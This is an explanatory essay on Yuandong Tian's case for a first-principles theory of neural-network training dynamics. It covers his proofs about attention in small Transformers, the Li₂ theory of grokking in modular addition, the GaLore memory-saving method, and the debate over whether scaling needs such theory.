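# Yuandong Tian's argument that theory of training dynamics matters as models scale

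## What Tian argues and the research behind it

Yuandong Tian is a computer scientist who studies how neural networks learn. He was a research director at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. According to the speaker biography in Microsoft Research's *MSR Asia Theory Lecture Series*, he also led OpenGo, an efficient reproduction of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and in early 2025 ran a Meta group working on reasoning in the Llama language models. He left Meta in late 2025 and is one of eight co-founders of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that wants AI systems to take over much of AI research.

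Developers usually build models by making them larger, training them on more data with more computing power, and then measuring how well they do. Tian argues that this is not enough, and that people must understand how training produces what models know in order to build better models and to trust them. He has proved results about this process in small networks. Much of the rest of his case is expectation or opinion, and its strength depends on how far the proofs carry over to larger models.

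### How training changes a network

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values for them. For example, a model might have a single weight, w, and multiply its input by w to get its answer. If the training data hold one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6, the right weight is 3.

Suppose w starts at 1. The model outputs 2, and the squared error is 16. Increasing w would reduce the error, initially by 16 per unit of w. The gradient gives this direction and rate for each weight in a network, and gradient descent takes a small step in that direction. With a step of 0.05 times the gradient, w moves to 1.8. The gradient has then shrunk to 9.6, so the next step moves w to 2.28.

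The gap between w and 3 starts at 2, and each step multiplies it by 0.6, so after t steps the gap is 2 × 0.6ᵗ. This formula describes the model's training dynamics, meaning how a network's weights change step by step as it follows the gradient. It gives the gap at every step, including any step where someone might have stopped early, so nobody needs to run the model to know what it will do.

Training is difficult to analyze even when a model just multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, in succession. The gradient for a depends on b, and the gradient for b depends on a. If both weights start at zero, neither ever changes, although good solutions exist. A language model has billions of weights whose gradients depend on one another in this way, and there is no general method for solving the equations that describe how they change.

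As the weights of a large network change, units inside it come to respond to particular patterns in the input. These patterns are called features, and together they make up the network's representation, the way it encodes its input internally. Features matter for generalisation, which means giving correct answers on examples that were not in the training data. A model that had only stored "for 2, answer 6" would be useless on an input of 5, but the model that has reached w = 3 answers 15.

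Two other approaches to studying large networks don't need equations that describe training. The scaling laws used to build large models are formulas fitted to measured training runs. They predict how error falls as a model, its data or its computing budget grows. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, usually after training. Tian's work touches on both, but it starts from how the weights change during training.

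### The premises

Put in order, Tian's statements over three years amount to five premises:

1. Researchers mostly treat large models as black boxes.
2. A model's abilities come from its representation, which the gradient forms during training.
3. Mathematics can derive that process from the gradient equations.
4. Knowing how the process works helps people to build better models, especially when data or compute run short.
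5. People also need that knowledge in order to trust the models.

The remark about black boxes is a judgement on a research field, and interpretability researchers might well contest it. The claim that the gradient forms the representation is nearly true by construction, since little else changes the weights in ordinary training, but the claim that ability comes from the representation is empirical. The derivation is mathematical. Tian and his co-authors have carried it out for a few small networks, but it is still a prediction that anyone can do so for the networks people use. The benefit to model-building is also a prediction, which experiments could support or refute. The claim about trust is a judgement, because it depends on how much assurance one wants and whether testing a model from the outside could provide it.

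Tian's best argument for studying how a network trains, rather than what it could in principle compute, comes from his early work on the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Mathematicians had already shown that a Transformer with suitable weights can approximate practically any function. In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that several older and simpler methods can do the same, yet often perform far worse. This ability therefore can't explain the Transformer's success. The difference must come from the weights that training actually reaches, and only an analysis of training can show why it reaches them.

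That is a persuasive reason to study training, but it leaves open how to study it. One could train many networks, record their weights during training and look for regularities without deriving anything. Tian prefers what he calls a first-principles theory, which derives an explanation from the gradient equations instead of fitting one to observed behaviour.

### Solving small Transformers

Tian's method is to choose a network simple enough to solve, write down its gradient, follow the gradient through training, and then relax the simplifying assumptions one by one.

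*Scan and Snap* applied this to a Transformer with one self-attention layer and one decoder layer. The task was to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a sequence. Self-attention sets how much each earlier token counts towards the prediction, and the decoder turns the resulting mixture into probabilities for the next token. Tian and colleagues made three main assumptions, each of which removes a particular obstacle:

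- The model has no information about word order, so only the presence and frequency of tokens matter.
- Sequences are extremely long, so that a token's share of the sequence equals its probability and chance variation drops out.
- The decoder learns much faster than the attention layer, which makes it possible to solve for the decoder while treating attention as fixed.

They defended leaving out word order by citing experiments in which Transformers without position information still worked decently. They also restricted the data so that the next token determined which token ended the sequence, though several next tokens could share the same final token.

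Next they replaced the usual weights with two tables, each with one entry for every pair of tokens. One table, Z, governs how much weight an earlier token receives when a given token comes last. The other, Y, governs how strongly an attended token favours each possible next token. Nobody would train a real model in this form. OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so each table would need about 2.5 billion entries. On paper, however, the tables make the gradient short enough to work with. For the decoder it is

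Change in Y = η × f × (e − α)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps; f is the normalised mixture of tokens that attention passes on; e has a 1 for the correct next token and 0 elsewhere; and α holds the model's current probabilities. The raised T only arranges the numbers into a table. As in the one-weight model above, the gradient is the input times the error, up to a constant.

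These equations describe how attention changes during training. For example, suppose sequences end in "will" and continue with either "bark" or "meow". If "dog" appears only before "bark" but "the" appears before both, then "dog" is a distinct token and "the" is a common one. At the start, attention weights each token in proportion to its frequency. Training then reduces attention to common tokens and increases it for distinct ones. Among the distinct tokens, those that occur most often with the sequence's final word gain attention at the expense of rarer ones.

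Tian and colleagues proved that in their model, attention does not end up entirely on a single token. Training passes a phase transition after a time that grows with the number of possible next tokens and, much more slowly, with the size of the vocabulary. From then on, attention changes only logarithmically and looks frozen, though the gradient never reaches zero. The learning rates control when this happens. With the attention layer's rate held fixed, a higher decoder learning rate makes the freeze happen earlier and leaves attention spread over more tokens.

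This last result is useful because experimenters can test it by changing the learning rate. The team found the predicted pattern in synthetic data and in simple experiments on WikiText, a collection of text from Wikipedia. These experiments support the account for small models, but they cannot show that attention forms the same way in a network with dozens of interacting layers.

The follow-up, *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), addressed part of that gap by analysing Transformers with several layers. It also included the residual connection, which the earlier analysis had left out. This is a shortcut that carries a layer's input past the layer itself. The name stands for the joint dynamics of attention and the MLP, the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention in a Transformer. *JoMA* "integrated out" attention by folding its effect into the equations for the feed-forward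 layers, which left only one set of equations to follow.

With the assumptions relaxed, attention still becomes steadily more concentrated if the units are linear, meaning that their output is proportional to their input. This agrees with earlier work. But for nonlinear units, which real networks use, Tian and colleagues predicted that attention first narrows to the most salient tokens and then widens to include less salient ones. A correct theorem about a simplified network can therefore give the wrong direction of change, late in training, for a more realistic one. *JoMA* also gives a qualitative account of how layers combine tokens into hierarchies, for data generated by a hierarchical process.

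The third example concerns a known failure called the reversal curse. Language models that have learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), which Tian co-authored, traces this failure to the gradient. In the simplified models it studies, training that strengthens the link from A to B need not strengthen the link from B to A, because the two links are separate weights. The proof tracks the probabilities of the trained pairings through training, then works out what happens to the loss on the reversed question. The theory explains something that users of large models had noticed, which neither of the 2023 papers set out to do.

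Tian has used the same procedure since. His 2025 theory, Li₂, applies it to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on unseen ones.

### From explanation to a case about AI development

In 2023, the stated aim of this work was explanation. The claims about building and trusting models became prominent later, mostly in interviews.

Tian took the argument to two workshops on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. He was an invited speaker at one, held at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Tian (2024) stated the first two premises almost explicitly in *Understanding Foundation Models via the Lens of Training Dynamics*, for the other workshop, at the ICML conference that year. He wrote that most studies treat the models as black boxes, which makes it hard to understand how high-level representations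 emerge from optimisation. He offered an explanation of "many counterintuitive behaviors". The abstract contains no forecast about scaling or argument about safety.

Tian's February 2025 talk in the Microsoft Research series covered both how a model learns, through the training dynamics of self-attention, and what it learns, including algebraic, hierarchical and spectral structures in its representations. He also hoped the analysis might shed light on a "possible unification of neural and symbolic representations", meaning a common description of the numerical patterns inside a network and the explicit rules of algebra or logic. The abstract presents this only as a possibility.

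In an October 2025 interview with Tencent, Tian gave a view of the loss function that follows from this argument. The loss function is the formula that scores a model's error, such as the squared error in the example above. Tian regards it as only a proxy, useful because it produces useful gradients. In the one-weight model, the squared error of 16 mattered only because it pushed w upwards, and a different penalty that pushed w the same way would also have brought it close to 3. On this view, a language model becomes capable because predicting the next word happens to generate gradients that build good features, not because of the prediction task itself.

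The reversal curse gives the idea some support, since a model can reach a very low loss on "A is B" and still fail on "B is A". But the loss also matters, because it determines the gradient, and Tian builds a particular choice of loss into the equations from the start of every derivation.

By November, Tian had cast doubt on traditional scaling laws in an interview with Silicon Valley 101, a Chinese video channel, according to The Star's *Meta Platforms' AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025).

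The channel interviewed him again in June 2026, after the announcement of his new company. A written version appeared on the Chinese news site Huxiu as 虎嗅网's *在AI时代，我们该如何找到自己的意义？* (2026) ("In the age of AI, how do we find our own meaning?"). Silicon Valley 101 also posted the interview on the portal NetEase as 网易's *46.5亿估值的RSI新旅途、AI自进化、职场“蒸馏”与当代生存法则* (2026), with a note that the text is adapted from the video, so its phrasing may not be exactly his.

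In that interview, the interviewer, Chen Qian, recalled Tian saying that people must solve interpretability whether scaling succeeds or fails. Tian replied that interpretability matters more than it used to, both for safety and for saving computation. Training a model can occupy thousands or tens of thousands of processors, and developers who do not understand the model often have to wait until the end to learn whether it is any good. Tian suggested that they might save much of that computation if they could tell earlier how the model was developing.

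Researchers can interpret a finished model without a theory of how it was trained. Judging a half-trained model is harder because it also requires some idea of which features will grow, which will fade and when the process will settle. *Scan and Snap* answered those questions for a single layer of attention. Tian described the saving to 虎嗅网's readers as a possibility, and in that answer he named no training run in which anyone had achieved it.

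## How small networks move from memorising to generalising

Tian's most complete theory explains the long delay in grokking between memorising and generalising. During the delay, training accuracy is at or near 100%, so anyone watching only that number would conclude that learning had finished. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) derives the later generalisation from the gradient equations of a two-layer network. He calls the theory Li₂, after its three stages of lazy, independent and interactive learning.

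### The experiment

The network learns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 71 hours, numbered 0 to 70, 50 + 40 is 19, because the count returns to 0 after 70. There are 71² = 5,041 possible pairs of numbers to add. Tian trained the network on 2,016 of them and tested it on the rest.

Each input has 142 entries, 71 for the first number and 71 for the second. A single 1 marks each number, and all other entries are zero. This format doesn't indicate that 50 comes just before 51, so a network that has only stored its training sums has no basis for answering a new one.

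The network computes its answers as

Ŷ = σ(XW)V

- X holds the training examples, one per row.
- W holds the incoming weights of the hidden units, one column per unit. There are K = 2,048 units.
- σ is the activation, a nonlinear function that each unit applies to its total input. In the main theorems about features, σ(x) = x².
- V holds the output weights, which turn the units' responses into a score for each of the 71 answers.
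- Ŷ holds those scores, and Y holds the correct answers in the same format.

The loss is half the squared difference between Y and Ŷ, after subtracting each column's average. A tilde marks a table with its averages removed, as in Ỹ. F stands for the hidden responses σ(XW).

The network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. Xu (2026) repeated the experiment from 15 random starts in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* and got the same result. The networks fitted all their training examples by epoch 25 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With weight decay, accuracy on unseen sums typically passed 50% around epoch 102. Without it, no network passed 50% within 400 epochs.

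### Why a little weight decay matters

In the lazy stage, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values. The 2,048 random responses are varied enough for the output layer alone to fit the training data. What happens next depends on G, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. G is the output error multiplied by the output weights, so if the fit becomes perfect, the error and G are both zero and the hidden layer stops changing.

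Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. Take a single example with target y, and K hidden units that all respond to it with the same value f. The output layer minimises half the squared error plus η/2 times the sum of its squared weights, where η is the weight decay. The best value for each output weight is then fy/(Kf² + η), which leaves an error of ηy/(Kf² + η). Multiplying the two gives the gradient that reaches each hidden unit:

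G = ηfy² / (Kf² + η)²

This is zero when η = 0 and proportional to η when η is small. It also shrinks as K grows, because many units fit the example together, so each has a small output weight and the remaining error is smaller too.

Tian's Lemma 1 gives the same pattern for the whole network, once the output layer has settled:

G ≈ η / [(Kc₁ + η)(nc₂ + η)] × ỸỸᵀF̃

Here n is the number of training examples, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the activation. The label information is in the product ỸỸᵀF̃. Multiplying the hidden responses by Ỹᵀ adds them up for each answer, and multiplying by Ỹ then assigns each total to the examples with that answer. So if a unit happens to respond slightly more to sums that equal 19, the gradient increases its response to all the training sums that equal 19.

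In an infinitely wide network, G vanishes and no features form. Much earlier theory studied this case because its equations are easier to solve. Li₂ requires a network wide enough for the lemma's averages to hold but narrow enough for some gradient to get through. The lemma also assumes that hidden weights are normally distributed and that all inputs overlap to nearly the same degree. Modular addition meets the overlap condition only roughly, since two different pairs may share one number or none. In Tian's runs, two tables that the lemma treats as diagonal stayed diagonal to within 8%.

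Weight decay is sufficient for this process but not necessary. The label term also appears at the start of training, before the output layer has fitted the data, and at that stage it does not depend on η. Small initial weights or a high initial learning rate can let the hidden layer learn from this early gradient. Tian uses this to explain reports of grokking without weight decay.

The early gradient also suggested a practical change. At time t it is roughly

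G ≈ ỸV₀ᵀ + t ỸỸᵀF̃

where V₀ holds the initial output weights. These are random, so the first term is noise, and starting the output layer at zero removes it. Tian found that this made networks learn modular addition faster for M = 41, 89 and 127, where M is the number of hours on the clock. In some tests with extra layers and scarce data the speed-up was tenfold, for example 100 epochs instead of 1,000. That is a real gain from theory, though in small networks trained with squared error.

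### Features as peaks

When G has the form above, the gradient for each hidden unit depends only on that unit's own weights, w. Tian's Theorem 1 shows that each unit then climbs an energy function:

E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

The vector σ(Xw) lists the unit's responses to all the training examples. Multiplying by Ỹᵀ adds up the responses for each answer and subtracts what that total would be if the unit responded equally to every example. The double bars and the square mean that these differences are squared and summed. Suppose there are two answers with two examples each. A unit that outputs 3 on both examples of the first answer and 1 on both examples of the second has totals of 6 and 2, which are 2 above and 2 below their average, so E = ½(4 + 4) = 4. A unit that outputs 2 on every example has E = 0. High energy means that the unit's response depends strongly on the answer.

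Theorem 2 identifies every peak of this function when σ(x) = x², the training data include all M² pairs and w has a fixed length. For modular addition with odd M, each peak is a wave with a single frequency. With M = 71 there are 35 frequencies, and their peaks are equally high.

A short calculation shows why waves work. Let θ = 2πk/71 for some whole number k, and give the unit a weight of cos θa for the first number, a, and cos θb for the second, b. Its response is

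(cos θa + cos θb)² = cos²θa + cos²θb + cos θ(a + b) + cos θ(a − b)

When we average over the 71 pairs that share an answer, the first two terms become a constant and the last averages to zero, which leaves cos θ(a + b). This wave repeats every 71 steps, so its value depends only on the answer. The unit has learned a property of the sum without storing any particular pair. A linear unit could not do this because every number appears equally often with every answer, so its totals would be the same for every answer.

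Interpretability researchers had already found such waves by examining the insides of trained networks. Li₂ derives why gradient descent produces them. Theorem 3 shows that, with these waves, 2M − 2 units are enough to reproduce every answer under some further assumptions, including complex-valued weights and no weight decay on the output layer. For M = 71 that is 140 units, compared with 5,041 if each unit memorised one pair.

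We cannot tell from the energy function which peak a given unit will reach. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that frequencies compete within each unit. The winner is the one that starts out strongest and whose waves in the incoming and outgoing weights are best aligned. A single unit's response still contains unwanted terms such as cos θ(a − b), but they showed that units with the same frequency and evenly shifted waves cancel these out, much as a majority vote cancels individual errors. Like Tian's, their proofs mostly use the quadratic activation, but they replace squared error with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, so the waves are less likely to be an artefact of Tian's loss.

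### How much data generalisation needs

Theorem 2 uses every possible pair, which leaves nothing to generalise to. Theorem 4 deals with a random sample. Suppose someone draws n pairs uniformly at random, with

n ≳ d²M log(M/δ)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the energy function calculated from the sample keeps its peaks for features of dimension d. The sign ≳ means "at least some constant times", and the theorem does not give the constant. For modular addition, d = 1, but d can be larger for other group operations that Li₂ covers, such as combining rotations or reordering objects. The proof again assumes σ(x) = x².

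The number of samples required therefore grows like M log M, while the number of possible pairs grows like M². For M = 1,000, M log M is about 7,000, compared with a million possible pairs. Allowing a 5% chance of failure raises the figure to about 9,900. Neither figure includes the constant factor.

The logarithm comes from sampling noise. Each answer has about n/M training examples. At a peak, shifting some weight to another frequency lowers the energy with a definite slope, and the missing pairs distort that slope by roughly √(log(M/δ) / (n/M)). The peak remains a peak if the distortion is smaller than the slope, so the number of examples per answer has to grow with log M. Tian derived this scaling law from the equations, and it concerns the data needed for one kind of task, so it differs from the scaling laws developers use to plan large models.

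His measurements fit the theorem well. As M grows, the share of pairs needed for generalisation falls roughly as (log M)/M, for prime and composite M and for several other groups. The theorem leaves the constant open, so this tests only the shape of the curve, not its height. Even that test is fairly weak, because log M rises by only about half between M = 23 and M = 127, two of the sizes he used, and a slightly different formula might also fit.

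Theorem 4 guarantees that a good peak exists, but training may not reach it. Tian describes a landscape with generalisation peaks, where a unit responds to a wave, and memorisation peaks, where it responds to particular training pairs. Plentiful data preserve the generalisation peaks, but very unrepresentative data can leave only memorisation peaks. Theorem 5 proves this for an extreme case in which all the training examples share one answer.

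With an intermediate amount of data, both kinds of solution can exist, and the learning rate can decide which one the network learns. With M = 127 and 3,225 training pairs, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to waves, while 0.005 led to memorisation. That sample is about five times M log M, so a network can comfortably satisfy the formula and still memorise. The memorising solutions had much higher energy. Tian concludes that when data are scarce, long training can move a network from generalising back to memorising.

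Memorisation at a peak differs from the early fit in the lazy stage, when the output layer relies on random responses. In grokking, a network leaves that early fit and generalises, but a network that has settled on a memorisation peak may never do so.

The absence of grokking can also be a good sign, if features form so quickly that generalisation is not delayed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on 1,882 of the 9,409 sums for M = 97, and reports that models trained on larger shares of the data generalised without the usual delay.

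### Filling in the missing features

If every unit learned alone, many would learn the same feature and some frequencies might go unused. In the third stage, the hidden weights are no longer random, so the approximation that treated the units as independent no longer holds, and the units begin to affect one another.

Tian's Theorem 6 shows that when two units still respond alike after accounting for what the other units explain, each one's gradient subtracts part of the other's response, which pushes them to respond differently. Theorem 7 shows that once the network has learned some frequencies, the gradient creates a new energy function with peaks only at the ones it has not yet learned. Theorem 7 again assumes the quadratic activation.

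Xu checked the rule behind Theorem 6 on the 200 most similar pairs of units. Agreement rose from 86.5% at epoch 50 to 98.5% at epoch 300, and reached 100% with ReLU, a more common activation. But the rule is algebraic and holds for any set of responses, so any disagreement must come from approximation or rounding in the check. The typical similarity of these pairs rose from 0.20 to 0.64 over the same period. This result is more informative because it means the repulsion has much more to act on late in training, as Li₂ predicts. Xu did not test Theorem 7.

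Tian uses the same need for variety to explain Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon rescales the gradient so that all its directions have equal strength. When many units already follow one frequency, that frequency dominates the ordinary gradient, and Muon reduces its share.

Tian compares this to collecting coupons. If units land at random on 35 equally likely frequencies, it takes about 145 of them on average to cover the full set. His Theorem 8 puts the number needed with Muon at

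2⁻ᵃT₀ + (1 − 2⁻ᵃ)L

where T₀ is the number needed without Muon, L is the number of frequencies and a describes the spread of the initial weights. With a = 2, the 145 units fall to about 63. The theorem assumes simplified equations and units that train one after another, which is not how anyone uses Muon. In a test with M = 71 and few hidden units, Muon did reach a lower test loss than the popular optimiser Adam. This makes variety a plausible reason for Muon's success, but there may be others.

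### Deeper networks

Tian also extends the argument to networks with more layers. He shows that if the upper layers are still random and the activation has a convenient form, a weaker and noisier version of the label term reaches the lowest layer. That layer can start learning first, and each layer above it then receives more useful inputs. The calculation suggests that residual connections help because they give lower layers a cleaner gradient.

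This is a sketch of how learning could begin. Tian does not identify the peaks for the upper layers, and he leaves the interactions between layers to future work. In his experiments with two, three and four layers, the lowest layer still learned distorted waves, and grokking took longer with more layers.

### Later work and rival explanations

Tian used language models extensively to find his proofs. He writes that he corrected many subtly wrong attempts by the models. Other researchers' results are therefore a useful check, and several 2026 papers support the broad picture. In one, He and colleagues describe grokking as memorisation followed by two phases of generalisation, and say that Tian's three stages resemble what they saw. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) adopts Tian's two-layer network and hidden-layer gradient, but uses a different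 branch of mathematics to compare the solutions that training can reach.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) moved furthest from Tian's set-up. They used cross-entropy, ReLU and an optimiser related to Muon whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is. In 20 runs with M = 31, the training loss varied by less than 8% over a period they had chosen in advance, while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. A new output layer fitted to the hidden responses reached 90% accuracy over 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so useful features were present well before the network's output layer used them effectively. Their proofs start from specially constructed weights, and they have not proved that training from ordinary random weights leads to such weights.

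Li₂ gives little indication of how long the delay lasts, and Tian lists the time between stages among its limitations. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) also start from the error that weight decay leaves behind, and they predict a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. The prediction held across a grid of 7,560 small networks and, less exactly, 1,890 single-block Transformers. They also found that weight decay above a certain limit stops features from growing or prevents the network from fitting its data at all.

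Xu's timings agree only roughly. When weight decay was cut from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the network reached 50% test accuracy at epoch 1,094 instead of epoch 174. That is about six times as long, not ten, and the epoch 1,094 figure comes from a single run. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 did not speed this up.

Pracher and colleagues cite Tian's paper but call their own account the first quantitative theory to link delayed generalisation to the start of feature learning. Tian's theory predicts which features a network learns and how much data it needs to learn them, while Pracher and colleagues' theory predicts when the network generalises.

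A harder problem for both is that some linear models also grok, even though their features never change. Pracher and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that derive the delay in such models, one of which finds the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay. A delay of the right length is therefore no evidence that a network is learning features, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out. When Pracher and colleagues examined the network for M = 97, they found that wave patterns kept strengthening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already at its ceiling for much of that time.

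## Theory and scale in building large models

Developers built today's large models without a theory of grokking, mostly by trying things and keeping what worked. Tian accepts that scaling by trial and error works in the short term. He argues that understanding has more potential, and that this will become clear when good training data become scarce. He also says that one good insight can save thousands of GPUs, the processors used to train these models.

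A summary of Tian's views above the June 2026 interview on 虎嗅网 includes a stronger claim, that scaling by piling up computing power is unsustainable and that companies will compete next on architecture, the design of the network itself. This wording comes from the summary and is not a quotation from Tian.

The claim about ceilings concerns the future, but we can already look for insights that have saved something. It matters whether the theory came first, because a correct explanation of a method that already works may have contributed nothing to it. In Tian's work on small networks, his equations suggested starting the output layer at zero, but Muon already existed when he explained it.

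### GaLore and the memory cost of training

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. In *GaLore*, a project Tian co-advised, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated that training a Llama model with 7 billion weights takes at least 58 gigabytes. The weights take up 14 gigabytes and intermediate results take up 2. The other 42 hold the gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for every weight.

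GaLore shrinks those records. The gradient for one layer is a table, G, with m rows and n columns. If G has low rank, a few patterns mixed in different proportions reproduce nearly all of it. Every 200 steps or so, GaLore finds the r strongest patterns in the current gradient and stores them in a table P. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Multiplying G by Pᵀ compresses it from m × n numbers to r × n.
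2. Adam updates its averages and calculates a step at this smaller size.
3. Multiplying by P expands the step to full size, and the step changes all the weights.

With m = n = 4,096 and r = 1,024, Adam's averages would normally hold 33.6 million numbers. GaLore cuts this by 62.5%, to 8.4 million plus 4.2 million for P. An older method, LoRA, saves memory by freezing the weights and training a small low-rank addition to them, which limits what the model can learn. GaLore avoids that limit because P changes during training, so the total change to the weights can have full rank.

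The argument for why gradients have low rank extends the one-weight model, where the gradient shrank by a factor of 0.6 at every step. A table of weights has many directions, and the gradient shrinks at a different rate in each. For a class of networks that includes deep ReLU networks, Zhao and colleagues showed that the gradient has the form

G = (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ)

Here W holds the layer's weights, N is the number of examples in the batch, and A, B and C depend on the examples and the rest of the network. If A, B and C stay constant, each step multiplies the gradient in a given direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ measures how steeply the gradient changes in that direction. The directions with the smallest λ therefore come to dominate. Relative to them, the squared size of everything else falls at least as fast as

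[(1 − ηλ₂) / (1 − ηλ₁)]²ᵗ

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two smallest distinct values and t is the number of steps. If ηλ₁ = 0.01 and ηλ₂ = 0.05, this is about 0.0003 after 100 steps.

In a real network, A, B and C change as the other layers learn, and Zhao and colleagues say only that they can stay roughly constant for some time. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but people run GaLore with Adam. The general bound is too loose to justify keeping only a quarter of the patterns, as in the example above, because it brings a measure of the gradient's rank down only to half the maximum.

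The case for GaLore rests mainly on experiments. It cut the memory for Adam's records by up to 65.5% while maintaining performance when training Llama models with 1 and 7 billion weights on up to 19.7 billion tokens. A version that stores the records in 8 bits cut total training memory by 63.3%, which made it feasible to train the larger model on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

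Researchers knew before this theory that gradients have low rank. Zhao and colleagues cite work going back to 2018 that used the property to reduce communication between processors, and later to save memory. But their analysis gave reasons to compress the gradient instead of the weights, and to keep its strongest directions. For Transformers, they used Tian's *JoMA* framework to prove that the gradient becomes low-rank in one set of feed-forward weights. The mathematics of simplified models thus led fairly directly to a tool that works on 7 billion weights.

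Later work has built on GaLore and found weaknesses in it. *Fira* (2024) attributes GaLore's inferior performance to the gradient information it discards. *GaLore 2* (2025) lists several open questions, including how the method would scale to real pre-training and how switching from one set of patterns to the next works. These switches allow GaLore to train the weights fully, but the original convergence proof assumes that P never changes. By May 2026, the method was established enough for a survey of optimisers, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), to treat it as representative of its class.

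GaLore is decent evidence that analysing gradients can reduce the amount of hardware needed. But it saves memory, not computation, so it helps most when a developer needs more GPUs because of memory limits.

### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Developers now put a lot of computing power into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, such as maths questions, and a program checks the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that this training leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers, changes nearly all of them.

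Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the difference in *The Path Not Taken*, a project on which Tian was one of three senior advisers. They compared published models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model, with 1.5 billion weights, but used different data and algorithms. The runs tended to change the same weights. In one block of the network, the overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. The pattern is real, though their description of it as "highly consistent" seems a bit strong.

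Their explanation has three parts:

- Each update keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was, which limits how far the weights can move.
- The structure that earlier training left in the weights steers the change away from the network's most influential directions.
- The 16-bit number format hides small changes. A weight just above 1, for example, can move only in steps of 1/128, so a much smaller change disappears in rounding.

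Zhu and colleagues prove limits on how far the weights and their main directions can move. They support the second part's claim about where the change goes with argument and measurement, not proof. The measurement is indirect because calculating the curvature of the loss would have taken too much computation. Their theory is therefore only partly a first-principles theory in Tian's sense.

The experiments are better than the proofs. When the team raised the learning rate enough for small changes to be stored, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. In another test, they rearranged the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-weight model without changing what the network computed. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others, so the pattern depends on how the weights are arranged rather than on fixed positions in the network.

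Zhu and colleagues also used the theory to predict that PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that trains the most influential directions, would not improve on ordinary LoRA in reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning avoids those directions. Schulman's 2025 report on LoRA had suggested that PiSSA would help. In tests on models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, PiSSA had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier.

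They then trained only the weights that, by their account, are easy to change, about 70% of the total. This followed nearly the same course as ordinary training and reached nearly the same final accuracy. Training only the most influential half of the weights gave the worst results.

In this case, the theory began as an explanation of something others had noticed, but it came before the PiSSA result and could have helped someone avoid a failed run. It has not yet led to a better model than ordinary training produces. So far, it has mostly helped developers see which fine-tuning methods not to reuse.

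As another example, Tian says his team at Meta found a problem in the design of a model's attention. His earlier analysis of attention may have helped, but engineers also find design faults by comparing test results. The account is Tian's own, and to credit theory we would need to know how his team found the problem and how much fixing it improved the model.

### What scaling has achieved without a theory

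The opposing case is that scaling has worked. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of the company's progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. He wrote that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data.

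The record gives each model's loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) ("Humanity is running out of time: AI may see 'avalanche' acceleration in 2027"). Models that scored around 0.76 were repeatedly producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems.

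Loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4 and models that do original mathematics, which means the probability that a model typically gave the correct token rose only from about 40% to about 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

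This counts against the expectation that scaling would soon stop producing gains. But we can't tell from the curve alone how much of the acceleration came from computing power and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against the computation each model used, which OpenAI's chart leaves out.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of LessWrong, a forum where AI is widely discussed, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. According to gw, one model then combined two years of ordinary research improvements around March 2026, and spare computing power allowed further rapid increases in scale. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

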